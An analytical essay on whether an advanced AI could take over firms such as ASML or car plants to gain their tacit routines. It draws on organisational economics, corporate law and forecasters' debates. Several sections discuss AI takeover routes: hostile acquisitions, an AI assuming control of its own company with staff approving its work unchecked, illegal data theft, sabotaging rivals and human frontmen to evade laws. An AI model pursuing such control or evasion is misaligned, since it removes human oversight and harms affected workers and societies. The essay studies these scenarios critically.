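# Taking over existing firms to obtain their working routines: could an advanced AI do it?

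## Routines, tacit knowledge and the ways of taking control of a firm

Companies often buy other companies to obtain something they lack, such as a research group or a well-run factory. The buyer (the acquirer) could in principle build the same thing itself, but this is slow because much of what the bought firm (the target) can do depends on habits that its staff worked out together and never wrote down. An advanced AI, meaning here a system that plans and manages at least as well as capable people do, would have the same difficulty, because it could not learn these habits from the firm's manuals. Could it instead take over the firm, keep the workforce, and use their know-how without learning it?

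Whether an advanced AI could obtain a firm's working routines by taking it over depends first on what sort of thing the know-how is. The standard account, by the economists Nelson and Winter (1982) in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, starts from individual skill. A swimmer stays afloat partly by keeping more air in the lungs than usual, and most swimmers do not know that they do this. The example comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, as does the idea of tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but have not written down and may be unable to state. Know-how can be more or less tacit. Algebra is easier to convey in words than carpentry, and in emergencies people on the ground have talked an untrained passenger through landing a small plane by radio.

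A routine is an organisation's counterpart to an individual's skill. It is a repeated pattern of coordinated work that several people carry out, each knowing only part of it. (Nelson and Winter use the word more loosely, sometimes for one person's skill.) People coordinate this work through a flow of messages. For example, a worker on the ground sees that a load must come down slightly and makes a hand signal, and the crane operator reads the signal and lowers the hook. Neither ability is useful without the other. Most messages are less explicit. A worker on an assembly line can see what to do next from the half-finished car that arrives, and a newcomer has to learn the local meaning of a phrase like "too hot". Each person's response changes the situation of someone else, who responds in turn.

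A firm's routines can run without anyone understanding all of them. Nelson and Winter write that organisations "remember by doing". Performing a routine keeps it in memory, and parts that nobody exercises deteriorate. Files, manuals and equipment that stays where people expect it also help preserve it. Nelson and Winter argue that a complete written account cannot exist, because much of the knowledge is tacit in the individual members. They add that the quantity of information may far exceed what any one human memory could hold. An AI's memory could be far larger, so the quantity need not be an obstacle for it. The tacit knowledge is harder to obtain, because no document contains it and an interview may not bring it out.

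The firm worth taking over is therefore a going concern, one that is still operating with its staff, customers, suppliers and equipment in place. A plant that closed two years ago may still have its machines and files, but nobody has performed its routines since.

### A repair crew

Stewart Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* gives an example of the problem from photocopier repair at Xerox in the 1980s. It retells the fieldwork of Julian Orr, a Xerox anthropologist who took the company's repair course before studying its technicians. The technicians belonged to regional teams but mostly worked alone in customers' offices. They ate together whenever they could, and told each other about strange faults over those meals.

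One story was about an upgraded circuit board. Before the upgrade, a short circuit in a dicorotron (one of four parts that control the electric fields used for copying) could burn out the board. The new board did not burn out, but the machine crashed and displayed error code E053, which had many possible causes. The manual's entry for E053 did not include dicorotrons in its list of components to replace. If a technician ran the machine to failure repeatedly, it occasionally displayed a second code, F066, and the manual's entry for that code led directly to the fault. The man who told the story had spent four hours on the problem with a colleague.

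The fault first appeared with the upgrade, so an older manual could not have covered it. Two technicians diagnosed it, and others learned the diagnosis from the story. Individual machines also had their own quirks. Users caused about half of the problems, so part of the job was knowing which customer loaded paper with the curl the wrong way up. No technician could have written all this down, because each knew different parts of it and those parts kept changing.

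Some of the Xerox technicians' knowledge was written down in a database. Xerox researchers first built an expert system, an AI program of the period, and showed it to technicians in 1991. The technicians called it ingenious but not much use, because it covered common faults that everybody could already fix. The researchers then built Eureka, a database of tips that technicians submitted and checked themselves. In France they compared 40 technicians who had an early version with 40 similar ones who did not. Brand reports that after two months the first group had roughly 10% lower parts costs and 10% shorter service times. This was a small test by the system's own designers, but it suggests that a good deal of apparently tacit knowledge is merely unwritten, and that people will write it down if they have a reason to. The database was also never complete. Within a year of the national launch,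 the French technicians were adding about one validated tip a day.

### What passes to the buyer

Xerox had profited from these crews for years while many of its managers misunderstood what they did. This is mildly encouraging for a would-be acquirer, because it means an owner can get the output of a routine without understanding it. But Xerox had hired the crews itself, while a new owner has to get them from someone else, and some things can be legally transferred much more reliably than others.

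A buyer of shares acquires the company as a legal person, so the company keeps its equipment, patents, records and side of each contract, although some contracts let the other party leave when control changes. A merger has much the same effect. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 259 of the corporation law (reproduced in Justia, 2025) gives the surviving company all the property, rights and powers of the companies that merged, along with their debts and duties. The section covers real estate, liens and creditors but does not mention staff.

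Employment contracts may also pass to the new owner. European law provides for this when a business changes hands, as the Merckx judgment of 1996 (BAILII copy) sets out. But workers may refuse to move. In *Katsikas and others v Konstantinidis and others*, Mr Katsikas had refused to work for the new owner, and the old one had dismissed him. The European Court of Justice held in 1992 that the directive then in force did not stop an employee from objecting to the transfer, but that member states need not preserve the old job for someone who objects. Maes (2022), in *Can employees object to transferring to a new employer?*, reports that employees in a majority of the countries surveyed have no right to object. Employees in those countries can usually still resign.

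The sale of a firm does not transfer the staff's willingness to stay or their habit of reading one another's signals correctly. Polanyi, whom Nelson and Winter quote, watched an imported machine for blowing lamp bulbs fail for a whole year in Hungary to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine ran successfully in Germany. This is a reason to buy the whole firm and not just its equipment, but if the staff then leave, the buyer may be left with equipment that no one can run properly.

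### Routes to control

The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* places a corporation's business under the direction of its board, unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. Most routes to control are therefore ways of choosing the board or influencing the managers it appoints.

- Buying all the shares. The owner can replace the whole board and through it order anything lawful, from a new filing system to the closure of the firm.
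- Buying a controlling stake. A holder of most of the votes can usually remove directors without giving a reason and so order nearly as much, but other shareholders can challenge deals between the firm and its controller unless disinterested directors or shareholders approved them or the terms are fair.
- Making a hostile bid. The Delaware Code's *§ 251. Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations* requires a resolution from each company's board, so a bidder whom the board refuses has to buy shares directly from their holders. A bidder who gets a majority can order what any majority holder can, though sometimes only after a delay: where directors serve staggered three-year terms, shareholders can normally remove them only for cause, and winning most of the seats takes two annual elections.
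- Appointing the management. Somebody with a contractual right to name most of the directors, or enough influence to place the chief executive, can set budgets, hiring and procedures for as long as the appointees cooperate and keep their posts. (Delaware directors must be natural persons, so an AI would need people in the seats.)
- Directing the firm as its main customer or adviser. A customer can specify the product, the delivery dates and the inspections, and can threaten to buy elsewhere; an adviser can order nothing and has only the weight that the managers give to the advice.

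Delaware amended its corporate law in 2025. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025) lists the three ways somebody can now count as a controlling stockholder: holding a majority of the votes for directors, having the same power through a contract or otherwise, or holding at least a third of the votes along with enough managerial authority to amount to the same thing. The state's supreme court has upheld the amendments, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of DGCL Amendments Adopted as SB 21* (2026). The definition determines which deals with the firm need special approval, but it doesn't give anyone power. An older American approach is a better guide to looser kinds of control. In two decisions in the 1930s, the US Supreme Court treated shareholding as only one source of influence, alongside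 management roles, historical ties, financial dependence and contract rights (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). An AI that supplied a small firm with most of its orders might have considerable influence over it without owning any of its shares.

An owner has advantages that a customer lacks, including a stronger bargaining position, which one branch of economic theory treats as the main point of ownership. But even a sole owner still depends on the people who know the routine to carry out an order. Nelson and Winter have in mind firms too large for top managers to direct, or even observe, many of the details of the work.

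### Keeping a firm going and making it do something new

An acquirer may want the target to keep doing what it already does, or to do something else. Nelson and Winter treat these as the ends of a continuum, from "getting this production line working well, like it was yesterday" to opening a plant for a new and better product. Keeping existing routines going is easier but still takes work, because machines wear out, staff retire, and managers have to fit each replacement into the existing pattern. Redirecting the firm is harder because people have to learn new signals and perhaps new skills, and settle again who does what for whom.

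In Nelson and Winter's account, a routine is also a truce. Supervisors and staff have settled into a usual amount of work, complaint and checking, which need not match the official rules. In one of their examples, little productive work happens before 9:30 in an office that opens at 9:00. The terms are mostly unspoken, so people watch for signs that somebody means to change them. A reform that looks obvious to an outsider may be impossible because some group inside the firm sees it as an attack. An AI taking over the firm would be an outsider too, so even an excellent plan could meet this resistance.

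Doing more of the same, for example by opening a second plant, falls between the two ends. Here a takeover has a clear advantage over copying from outside. A rival who imitates a successful firm must guess at what it cannot see, whereas an owner can use the working plant as a template, let new staff learn from the people who hold each job, and move a few experienced workers to the new plant. Nelson and Winter expect even a few such transfers to save much of the cost of learning. They also warn that the copy will differ from the original, since some people teach badly and some would rather not reveal how easy their job is.

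Real purchases often mix these aims. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, bought its light-source supplier Cymer in 2013 to speed up work on a new generation of machines, according to Silicon Canals. ASML needed Cymer's existing competence to produce something new. Evidence about one aim is only weak evidence about the other, because a factory that runs as well as before under a new owner may have kept its routine because the owner asked for no change. Nelson and Winter raise the simplest version of the question in a footnote, asking how much difference it makes to a working plant if one very large corporation transfers it to another, but they write that they have not pursued it.

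### How the know-how gets lost

A firm most visibly loses working knowledge when employees leave. Often this does little harm, because the firm can hire somebody else who knows the machine or because the supervisor also knows the job. The danger is greater when only the person leaving knew something, such as what to do when a particular machine starts to vibrate too much. A successor has to work such things out nearly from scratch. Nelson and Winter add that advice from colleagues in adjacent jobs is not fully trustworthy, as they may be using the vacancy to reshape the job in their own favour.

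A second way is through mistakes in integration, which means merging the target's units, systems or procedures into the acquirer's. A change that looks like an improvement in one part of the firm can do damage in another, and nobody knows enough about the whole firm to see this in advance. Something similar happened at Xerox without a merger. When Orr's findings reached headquarters, some managers concluded that the technicians were wasting paid time on chat and proposed to cut it back. Brand reports that technicians in Colorado had received two-way radios and found that they helped with diagnosis, spare parts and training new colleagues. Headquarters reasoned that more efficient technicians meant it needed fewer of them, and it saved money on the radios by reducing their range, so they could no longer link everyone in the district. Brand clearly sympathizes with the technicians, but any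 owner who sees the cost of a habit and not its use could make the same error, and an AI working from the accounts would see the same figures.

Coordination can also break down even if everybody stays and nobody makes a foolish decision. A new supervisor may mistake the usual grumbling for defiance, or staff who are unsure whether the old understandings still hold may start doing only what their job descriptions require. Nelson and Winter note that a sudden return to the official rules can disrupt a working routine. Payroll records show departures but not this kind of breakdown, so researchers have to infer it from a fall in what the staff produce.

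## The argument over whether an advanced AI could buy what it cannot rebuild

People who forecast the effects of advanced AI disagree about how much it would need existing firms. Most have in mind something stronger than a good manager. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, describes superintelligence as a system better than the best humans at everything, including learning on the job. Even such a system might not know at first which settings keep a particular machine in a Taiwanese chip factory running. It could buy the firm whose staff know this, work it out itself, or find a way to do without the machine. The disagreement is largely about which of these would be quickest.

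### Relying on human industry for a while

*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the danger from superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it would not. Once a company has trained an AI, the company can run as many copies as its computers allow (the supplement's rough figure for GPT-5 in August 2025 is 200,000 at a time). For everything physical, the AI could "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it had developed something better. It could use existing robots to build better robot factories, and existing DNA synthesis laboratories to make its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed people.

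This argument covers machines and laboratories but leaves out the people who know how to run them. The journalist Timothy B. Lee raises that problem in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR. He imagines that every employee in the semiconductor industry disappears, while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each handle something very specific. Nobody can run this experiment, so "decades" is a guess. But Polanyi's Hungarian example involved a single lamp-bulb machine, and a chip factory has many machines that are harder to run.

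Cotra replies first that AI companies will already have trained their systems on this kind of work, because automating it is profitable, and second that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Such training seems to require access to people who are doing the job, which is a reason to own the firm or at least have a contract with it. The second reply is probably right in the long run, but the factory would make bad chips while the AI learned. Both replies are better arguments that an AI could eventually do without the staff than that it could start without them.

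The two also discuss a halfway stage in which an AI directs unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggests that a thousand such people might be enough to sustain a population of AIs, with robots doing the rest. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because someone has to be on site when a robot gets stuck, for example at a mine in Chile. At this stage the AI already has the know-how and needs people only for physical work. Taking over a firm makes most sense earlier, when the staff still have know-how that the AI lacks.

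Estimates of how long that earlier period would last differ widely. Kokotajlo thinks that superintelligences with government backing could build a robot economy that no longer depended on humans in about a year, though he allows that it might take several. Patel's off-the-cuff answer, for superintelligences arriving in early 2028, was 2040. The difference matters a lot to a buyer, because one that needs a factory's staff for only a year can tolerate a rate of departures that would be ruinous over ten.

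### Buying the car factories

In the same interview, Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027*, makes the most explicit proposal to buy firms. He points out that OpenAI was already worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined, so it could have bought their factories and started converting them to make humanoid robots. This would have been a poor investment in 2025, but a superintelligence that wanted robots might find it a good one.

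Alexander bases his estimate of how long the conversion would take on the American bomber programme of the Second World War, the fastest precedent he and his co-authors could find. The government bought some car factories and got car companies to convert others, and about three years after the decision, the factories were producing a bomber an hour. Alexander calls the process a comedy of errors, and thinks a superintelligence could do the same in about a year with the government removing obstacles. The factories would then be making a million robots a month, which he puts at roughly four times Tesla's output of cars.

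The three years come from the historical record, but the threefold speed-up is a judgement about how much of the delay came from bad management rather than the time people need to learn new work. Patel objects that bombers were much simpler than humanoid robots, and Alexander answers that the factories of the 1940s were simpler too. Neither discusses what the buyer would get. A car plant's routines are for making cars, so a new owner who wants robots must break up many of those routines. The owner would keep more general things, such as a workforce used to production lines, a maintenance department and a set of suppliers. In Nelson and Winter's terms, this is redirecting a firm, which is harder than keeping it going.

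Patel's broader doubt bears more directly on routines. He is not convinced that most progress comes from researchers, and gives the example of someone working on a process at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, who finds a different way to do it. Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He compares the superintelligences to modern people sent back to the Roman Empire, who know that steam engines are possible but have never built one. The superintelligences would have to learn by doing, in existing factories whose staff took orders from them, but he expects them to learn the same amount from much less practice.

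### The exchange about ASML

Car factories are an easy case in one respect, since there are many of them and they have several owners. ASML is the hard case because no other company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. It came up in the comments under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought. Davidson's main opponent there is evidently Kokotajlo, since the commenter calls *AI 2027* his own best guess and cites Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) as his own earlier post.

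Davidson discussed whether OpenBrain, the fictional leading company in *AI 2027*, could grow faster than the rest of the world combined after getting superintelligence about six months before anyone else. He saw existing companies as an obstacle. OpenBrain would grow faster if it drew on their knowledge, skills and machines, but they might refuse to cooperate unless they got a large share of the proceeds. He thought it would be much more efficient to work with ASML and TSMC, by selling them access to the AI or by acquiring them, than to leapfrog them. If OpenBrain tried to leapfrog them, the runner-up could team up with them and close some of the gap. ASML might also bargain hard, since it could wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead.

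Kokotajlo did not think that this changed the basic picture. He argued that OpenBrain could buy ASML, by a hostile takeover if necessary, or hire away some of its staff. Or it could offer ASML's suppliers enormous sums to supply OpenBrain instead, and build its own machines in less than six months. He also mentioned illegal ways of getting ASML's data and influencing its people. He thought ASML was close to the worst example anyone could find, because robots, raw materials and ordinary manufacturing have many more owners, who would find it hard to hold out together.

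Davidson agreed that ASML was one of the trickiest cases but thought that many parts of the chip supply chain have monopolies about as strong as TSMC's. He doubted that stealing the data would work, since companies like ASML already guard against it and keep the important information on machines with no internet connection and in people's heads. Going to ASML's suppliers instead would take many months, even for a far more efficient newcomer, because it would lack ASML's trade secrets and ASML built up its factories from many years of the suppliers' output.

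He made concessions too. The better OpenBrain's AIs were at strategy and persuasion, the more of the gains from trade they could capture. And if OpenBrain could stop anyone else from developing superintelligence for years, ASML would have nobody to wait for. Davidson called this probably his opponent's strongest argument. He then listed what he saw as the biggest cruxes:

- The size of the software intelligence explosion, a period in which AIs rapidly improve AI software without needing more chips.
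- The speed at which physical industry is growing as that period ends. This depends on the size of the software explosion and on how hard it is to build robots that quickly build more robots.
- How long OpenBrain is the only company with superintelligence, which depends on its lead, on the size of the software explosion and on whether it dares to sabotage its rivals.
- Whether OpenBrain can take nearly all the gains from trade with firms like ASML. That depends on its powers of persuasion and strategy, on how long its monopoly lasts, and on whether it can quickly rediscover everything those firms know with far fewer experiments.

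Only the last point on the list is about know-how. Nobody in the exchange had evidence for "less than six months" or for "many months", and I doubt any exists, because no one has tried using a superintelligence to replicate ASML.

Kokotajlo's three lawful options would also yield different things. Hiring some of ASML's engineers would bring in individuals without their usual colleagues. Going to the suppliers would provide components, but not all of them, because ASML owns Cymer. Only buying the company would provide the whole pattern of work. Davidson's remark that the knowledge is in people's heads is a strong objection to theft. It is a much weaker objection to purchase if the people stay and keep working together, though neither man discussed whether they would.

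### Replacing the old firms instead

Some writers expect AI to make existing firms obsolete, so that buying them would be a waste of money. The idea has roots in management theory. Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) argued that the processes that make a firm good at its present business can make it bad at a different one, which is why newcomers sometimes beat much richer incumbents. If a firm's routines are a truce among its staff, as Nelson and Winter describe them, then a newcomer with no staff would not have to renegotiate one.

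Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes such a newcomer, a firm whose workers and managers are all AIs. It can copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, as many times as it has computers to run the copies, and whatever one copy learns can pass to the others. Patel borrows the essayist Gwern Branwen's point that successful corporations do not clone themselves and take over every market, because they consist of people and cannot replicate their own culture. He then asks why an automated firm would pay another company's markup when it could do the same work internally.

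Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run by autonomous AIs?* that an AI could in principle acquire a thousand lifetimes of first-hand business experience. Many people might prefer to run their own company with an AI as adviser, but a single person could decide to have AIs start 100,000 companies at once. He thinks laws against this would be easy to get round by having a human frontman sign the paperwork.

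Patel gives his picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right. He imagines copying the AI equivalent of a star engineer with all its tacit knowledge, but some AI has to acquire that knowledge before anyone can copy it. An AI can perhaps do so from code and documents for much software work, but for a chip factory it may have to learn from the people who work there. Patel expects industry-specific knowledge and data to become a firm's main protection once skilled labour is cheap to copy. He says General Motors could hire or clone engineers as good as Tesla's and still lack Tesla's driving data. Such knowledge and data are a reason to buy an incumbent, even for a buyer who plans to discard its routines later.

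Replacement could also be slow. In the scenario *Looking back from 2041*, many companies run by people slow to adopt the technology go out of business because they cannot compete on price, but this happens over the mid and late 2030s. An AI in a hurry might prefer to buy existing firms. Replacement looks most plausible in trades where many firms do similar work in different ways, and least plausible for products like ASML's machines, which only ASML has managed to make.

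### Gaining control from inside

An AI may not need to buy a firm if it already works for one. *A model of the final phase* proposes that AIs will take over more and more of the management of the leading AI companies that own them. The post suggests imagining the company's AI in place of each chief executive, and adds that this may be half true already, since the executives surely consult their AIs on strategy. A commenter there said that AIs still fell short of the job in staying coherent over long periods, persuading people, and experience. On experience, the commenter wondered how much of a chief executive's work consists of learning the ways of particular subordinates and customers. An AI that had worked inside the company for years might know these, unlike one that had just bought it.

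*Machine organizations*, a post from 2026, distinguishes three ways an AI could take over a firm. An AI could seize control against the wishes of the people involved. Staff could hand over control informally, with the chief executive keeping the title while the AI does the planning and employees approve its work without seriously checking it. Or the board could openly appoint the AI. By the post's count, machines already accounted for over three quarters of researcher time at OpenAI, up from half in June, although an hour of an AI's time is not directly comparable to an hour of a person's.

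The post also gives an example of the limits of legal control. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Many employees publicly took his side, and he was back within days. The board had the formal power to run the company but could not use it against a workforce that was ready to leave. *Machine organizations* argues that employees therefore hold most of the power in such a company, and that this power will pass to the AI as it takes over their work.

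An AI that took control of an AI company from inside would not have to pay for it or find a seller. The staff would already be used to working with the AI, so there may be no sudden change to upset them. But the company's routines do not include making chip-printing machines, so the AI would still have to deal with ASML, though now with a company's money and legal standing. Control from inside may therefore be a way for the AI to become a buyer, as well as an alternative to buying.

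### The argument in five premises

The case for taking over firms depends on five claims, each of which assumes the ones before it.

1. The AI can pay. It cannot buy everything: Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, so even $1 trillion a year would buy only a quarter of one per cent of it annually. To overtake everyone else within nine months, a company that started with $1 trillion of capital would have to double it every month. Davidson would bet against that immediately after AI reaches human level, though he later came to think it more plausible once AI had improved further. A few essential firms are a much more modest aim, and a controlling stake costs less than a whole company. Purchases that AI companies have already made bear on this premise.

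2. The owner will sell. The ASML exchange is mostly about this, and so is an example of Davidson's in which American AIs tell German workers how to make robots in German factories. If several AI companies compete for the factories, he thinks, the German owners might keep most of the gains. A commenter replied that superintelligences would coordinate to prevent this, and that the peoples who supplied land and labour to European traders after 1500 did not keep most of the gains either. A high price is fatal only if the AI needs to keep most of the money. If it mainly wants the machines, it can overpay. Economic theory about what ownership adds to a contract bears on whether it needs to buy at all, and the law on whether an AI may control a company bears on whether the sale can go ahead.

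3. The staff stay. Employment and patent records show how many people leave after human buyers take over. Studies of how people respond to an AI as manager bear on whether those figures would carry over.

4. The routines survive. People may stay and still stop working well together. Experiments with small simulated firms can show this directly, and records of output from factories and clinics can show it at full scale. Surveys and case studies bear on whether it helps to leave the acquired firm alone.

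5. The output serves the AI's purpose. This is easy if the AI wants more of what the firm already makes, as it might with ASML, and harder if it wants robots from a car factory. The relevant evidence is about owners who changed what a firm did, including the companies that buyers have reorganised around AI.

An argument with this many steps can be weaker than it looks. If, for illustration, each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be about 33%. But the AI would not have to succeed every time. If three firms could each do the job, and the AI had an independent 33% chance with each, it would succeed at least once about 70% of the time. The chances would not really be independent, because whatever made workers leave one firm might well drive workers away from the next. For ASML's machines, there is also no second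 firm to try.

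## What economic theory says an owner gets

An AI that wanted ASML's machines could order them, as chipmakers do, without owning ASML. Economists usually explain what ownership adds with the property-rights theory of the firm, which is discouraging for a buyer who wants know-how. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) defines a firm as the assets it owns, such as machines, stock and client lists. A contract can give an outsider specific rights over those assets, but the owner holds the residual rights, meaning the right to decide everything that contracts and the law leave open.

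Their simplest example is a publisher who has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. The publisher then learns that another print run would be profitable, but the contract doesn't cover one, so whoever owns the press decides whether to print it. The extra run will probably go ahead because both sides gain from it, but a printer who owns the press can hold out for a larger share of the gain.

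It would be hard to write much of a routine into a contract, so the residual rights over a working factory could be valuable to an AI. They include the right to decide who may enter a room and whether it has cameras. Grossman and Hart assume that ownership does not in itself let the owner observe anything more, because a customer could arrange by contract any audit an owner could order. They add in a footnote that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right. For an AI that wants to watch people work, the footnote is probably more realistic than the assumption, since a supplier with valuable secrets is unlikely to let a customer film its engineers.

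Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership of an asset as solely the power to exclude other people from it. Buying a firm does not, "in the absence of slavery", give the buyer direct control over what its workers know. The owner influences workers through their need for the firm's assets. An engineer who can only earn a living with a particular machine has a reason to please whoever controls access to it. The owner can also dismiss one worker and keep the rest, whereas a customer of an independent firm can only stop dealing with the whole firm. Hart and Moore treat this as the crucial difference between owning a firm and contracting with it. However, the threat of dismissal is weak against a worker the owner cannot replace.

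### One machine and two engineers

Suppose that a machine and two engineers, Anna and Ben, produce output worth 100 a year. Without the machine or either engineer there is no output, and nobody can earn anything elsewhere. Hart and Moore divide such gains by the Shapley value, which is each party's average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(s-1)!\,(n-s)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})\bigr]$$

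Here S is a group that includes party i, s is its size, n is the number of parties, and v(S) is what the group can produce with the assets it controls. The owner, Anna and Ben can join in six orders. Whoever joins last adds the full 100, and the others add nothing. Each is last in two of the six orders, so each gets 33.3. Somebody who buys the machine takes over only the owner's 33.3.

Now suppose that the owner can easily replace Ben. The owner and Anna can produce 100 without him, so whichever of them joins later adds the 100, and they get 50 each. Hart and Moore had in mind a replacement from the labour market, but the split is the same if the replacement is an AI. The split changes if the AI does the job badly or can do more than one job.

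| What the owner's AI can do | Owner | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither job | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Ben's job, but output falls to 70 | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Ben's job, perfectly | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Either job, but not both at once | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Both jobs | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Short of replacing everybody, the owner does best with an AI that could do either engineer's job, because the owner can then make the engineers compete with each other. They could respond by bargaining together, as OpenAI's staff in effect did when the board dismissed Altman. Bargaining together would raise their combined share from 33.3 to 50.

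The table's figures apply when the AI belongs to the owner. If an outside supplier could withhold it, the owner and Anna would get 41.7 each, and Ben and the supplier 8.3 each. The split also depends on what the engineers could earn elsewhere. If a rival would pay each of them 20, only 60 of the 100 would depend on their staying. Splitting that 60 three ways gives the owner 20 and each engineer 40, which is 20 from the split plus the 20 they could earn elsewhere.

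An AI might have to learn Ben's job from Ben, who would lose his 33.3 a year by teaching it. The owner would gain only 16.7, because Anna would get the other 16.7, so the owner could not fully compensate Ben from its own gain. An AI with twenty similar factories could use what Ben taught it in all of them, so it could pay him well.

The exact figures shouldn't be taken seriously, but Hart and Moore argue that their simplest results need only the weaker assumption that a person's share shrinks as more people have to agree. Their definition of a dispensable worker is a more serious problem for routines. It assumes that losing the worker costs a fixed amount and doesn't change the value of anyone else's skills. If part of Anna's skill is reading Ben's signals, replacing Ben destroys that part too, and an AI that knows his job on paper may start well below 100.

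### Who bothers to learn

The theory is mainly about what people do before they bargain, especially whether they acquire skills that are useful in only one place. Hart and Moore imagine a yacht with a chef, a skipper and a rich customer. The chef can learn a cuisine that only this customer wants. Learning it costs the chef 100, and the customer values it at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the agreement of both the skipper and the customer, so the chef expects a third of 240, or 80, and does not learn. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef needs only the customer's agreement, because other skippers are easy to find. The chef then expects half of 240, or 120, and learns.

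A takeover can strengthen or weaken the incentive of the target's workers to learn. Before the sale, a worker who relied on a machine and on the guidance of the boss who owned it had to reach agreement only with that boss. Afterwards the worker must also reach agreement with the new owner, and has less reason to learn if the old boss is indispensable. But the new owner may also give the worker access to the acquirer's assets. Hart and Moore therefore expect common ownership to be efficient if the two firms' assets are useless apart, and harmful if the assets are unrelated. An AI that brought only money to a factory would be one more party for workers to share the gains with, but it would have a better case for owning the machines if its software made them more productive.

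Grossman and Hart argue that an owner cannot bind itself to intervene only where this would help, because residual rights are the powers that nobody managed to specify in advance. If it could, an acquirer could leave the target otherwise unchanged and pay its manager the unit's profit, and a purchase would never do any harm. A manager who knows that the owner cannot make this commitment may put less effort into running the firm well after selling it. A promise of autonomy is then only as credible as the owner's reputation for keeping such promises.

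These models leave out much of what happens in a workplace. Hart and Moore acknowledge that in theirs an employer never has to tell an employee anything, because the employee works out what to do alone. Bargaining also always ends in an efficient deal, so nobody leaves when their staying would be worth more to the group. In a later paper, *Incomplete Contracts and Ownership*, they suggest adding behavioural elements to explain why dealings can go wrong even after the parties have met and bargained. Hart and Holmstrom (2010), in *A Theory of Firm Scope*, observe that people with authority often use it without bargaining. In their model, people who feel badly treated respond by shading, which means doing only what they must. Shading is much closer to Nelson and Winter's broken truce than anything in the original theory.

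### Broken promises

Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, start from promises, which play little part in the bargaining models of Grossman, Hart and Moore. Much of what a firm owes its staff is an implicit contract, an unwritten understanding that a court would not enforce. Young employees may accept low pay because the firm pays older ones more than they currently produce. Others are willing to learn skills that only their firm can use because it has always rewarded people who did. They would not do this for managers they distrusted. Shareholders therefore benefit from appointing managers who keep their word, such as people who have spent 20 or 30 years in the firm and owe their rise to their colleagues.

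Some of the promises later become expensive, and the shareholders would be better off breaking them, but the managers refuse. A hostile bidder can remove those managers, cut pay or dismiss older staff, and use the savings to pay the shareholders a premium. Shleifer and Summers do not think this is always the motive. A bidder who only wants to stop wasteful investment may still leave employees much worse off if their jobs depended on that investment.

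Wages are so large compared with profits that small changes in pay can account for big premiums. If investors want a 10% return, a firm with annual sales of $100, wages of $70, materials costs of $20 and a profit of $10 is worth $100. Overpaying its staff by 5% costs $3.50 a year and lowers its value by 35%. Spending half of its profit every year on projects worth half their cost lowers its value by only 25%.

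Shleifer and Summers apply this to Carl Icahn's takeover of the airline TWA in 1985. They estimate that members of its three main unions lost at least $200 million a year. Discounted at 25% a year, and after subtracting the shares and profit-sharing that the workers received in return, the loss comes to about $600 million, compared with a takeover premium of $300–400 million. They admit that TWA does not strictly fit their model, because its old managers had bad relations with the unions and seem to have resisted the takeover to keep their own jobs.

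TWA also lost trained people. Within three months it had replaced about 2,500 of its 6,000 flight attendants with beginners at roughly half the pay. Shleifer and Summers suspect that the airline still became more efficient overall. This is some evidence that a firm can survive losing many experienced staff, though a new flight attendant can probably learn the work much faster than a new engineer in a chip factory.

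They also explain how people might leave even when everyone would be better off if they stayed. Suppose that experienced attendants earned $15 an hour before the takeover, are worth $10 to the airline and could earn $5 elsewhere. Any wage between $5 and $10 would suit both sides. But only the new owner knows the $10 figure, so the attendants may hold out for more than $10 and end up leaving with their skills. An AI might make this problem worse if it could estimate each worker's value much better than the workers could, because they would then have good reason to suspect its offers.

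Bengt Holmstrom, replying in the same volume, asked why shareholders needed a raider. If they could appoint trustworthy managers, they could also dismiss them once the promises became expensive, and they would not have to share the savings with a bidder. He thought it more likely that managers gave in to strong unions for a comfortable life and then could not credibly turn tough, while a raider arrived with a reputation for toughness. Shleifer and Summers had quoted former employees of the Trans Union Corporation, one of whom asked how anyone could go to another company after a merger and "give 100 percent of your effort". Holmstrom objected that, to judge the effect on society, they should have asked workers at firms that might be taken over next, because a sensible bidder has already allowed for the damage to trust in the firm it buys.

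Oliver Williamson offered another explanation for the wage cuts. Managers in industries protected from competition had paid high wages to avoid labour disputes. When deregulation or imports brought competition, firms could no longer afford those wages. On this account, customers eventually get the savings through lower prices, and the staff need not have had any special skills. Williamson thought Shleifer and Summers's examples fitted this explanation, and he named airlines among the recently deregulated industries. If he was right, TWA is weak evidence about what broken promises do to know-how, because there may have been less firm-specific know-how to lose.

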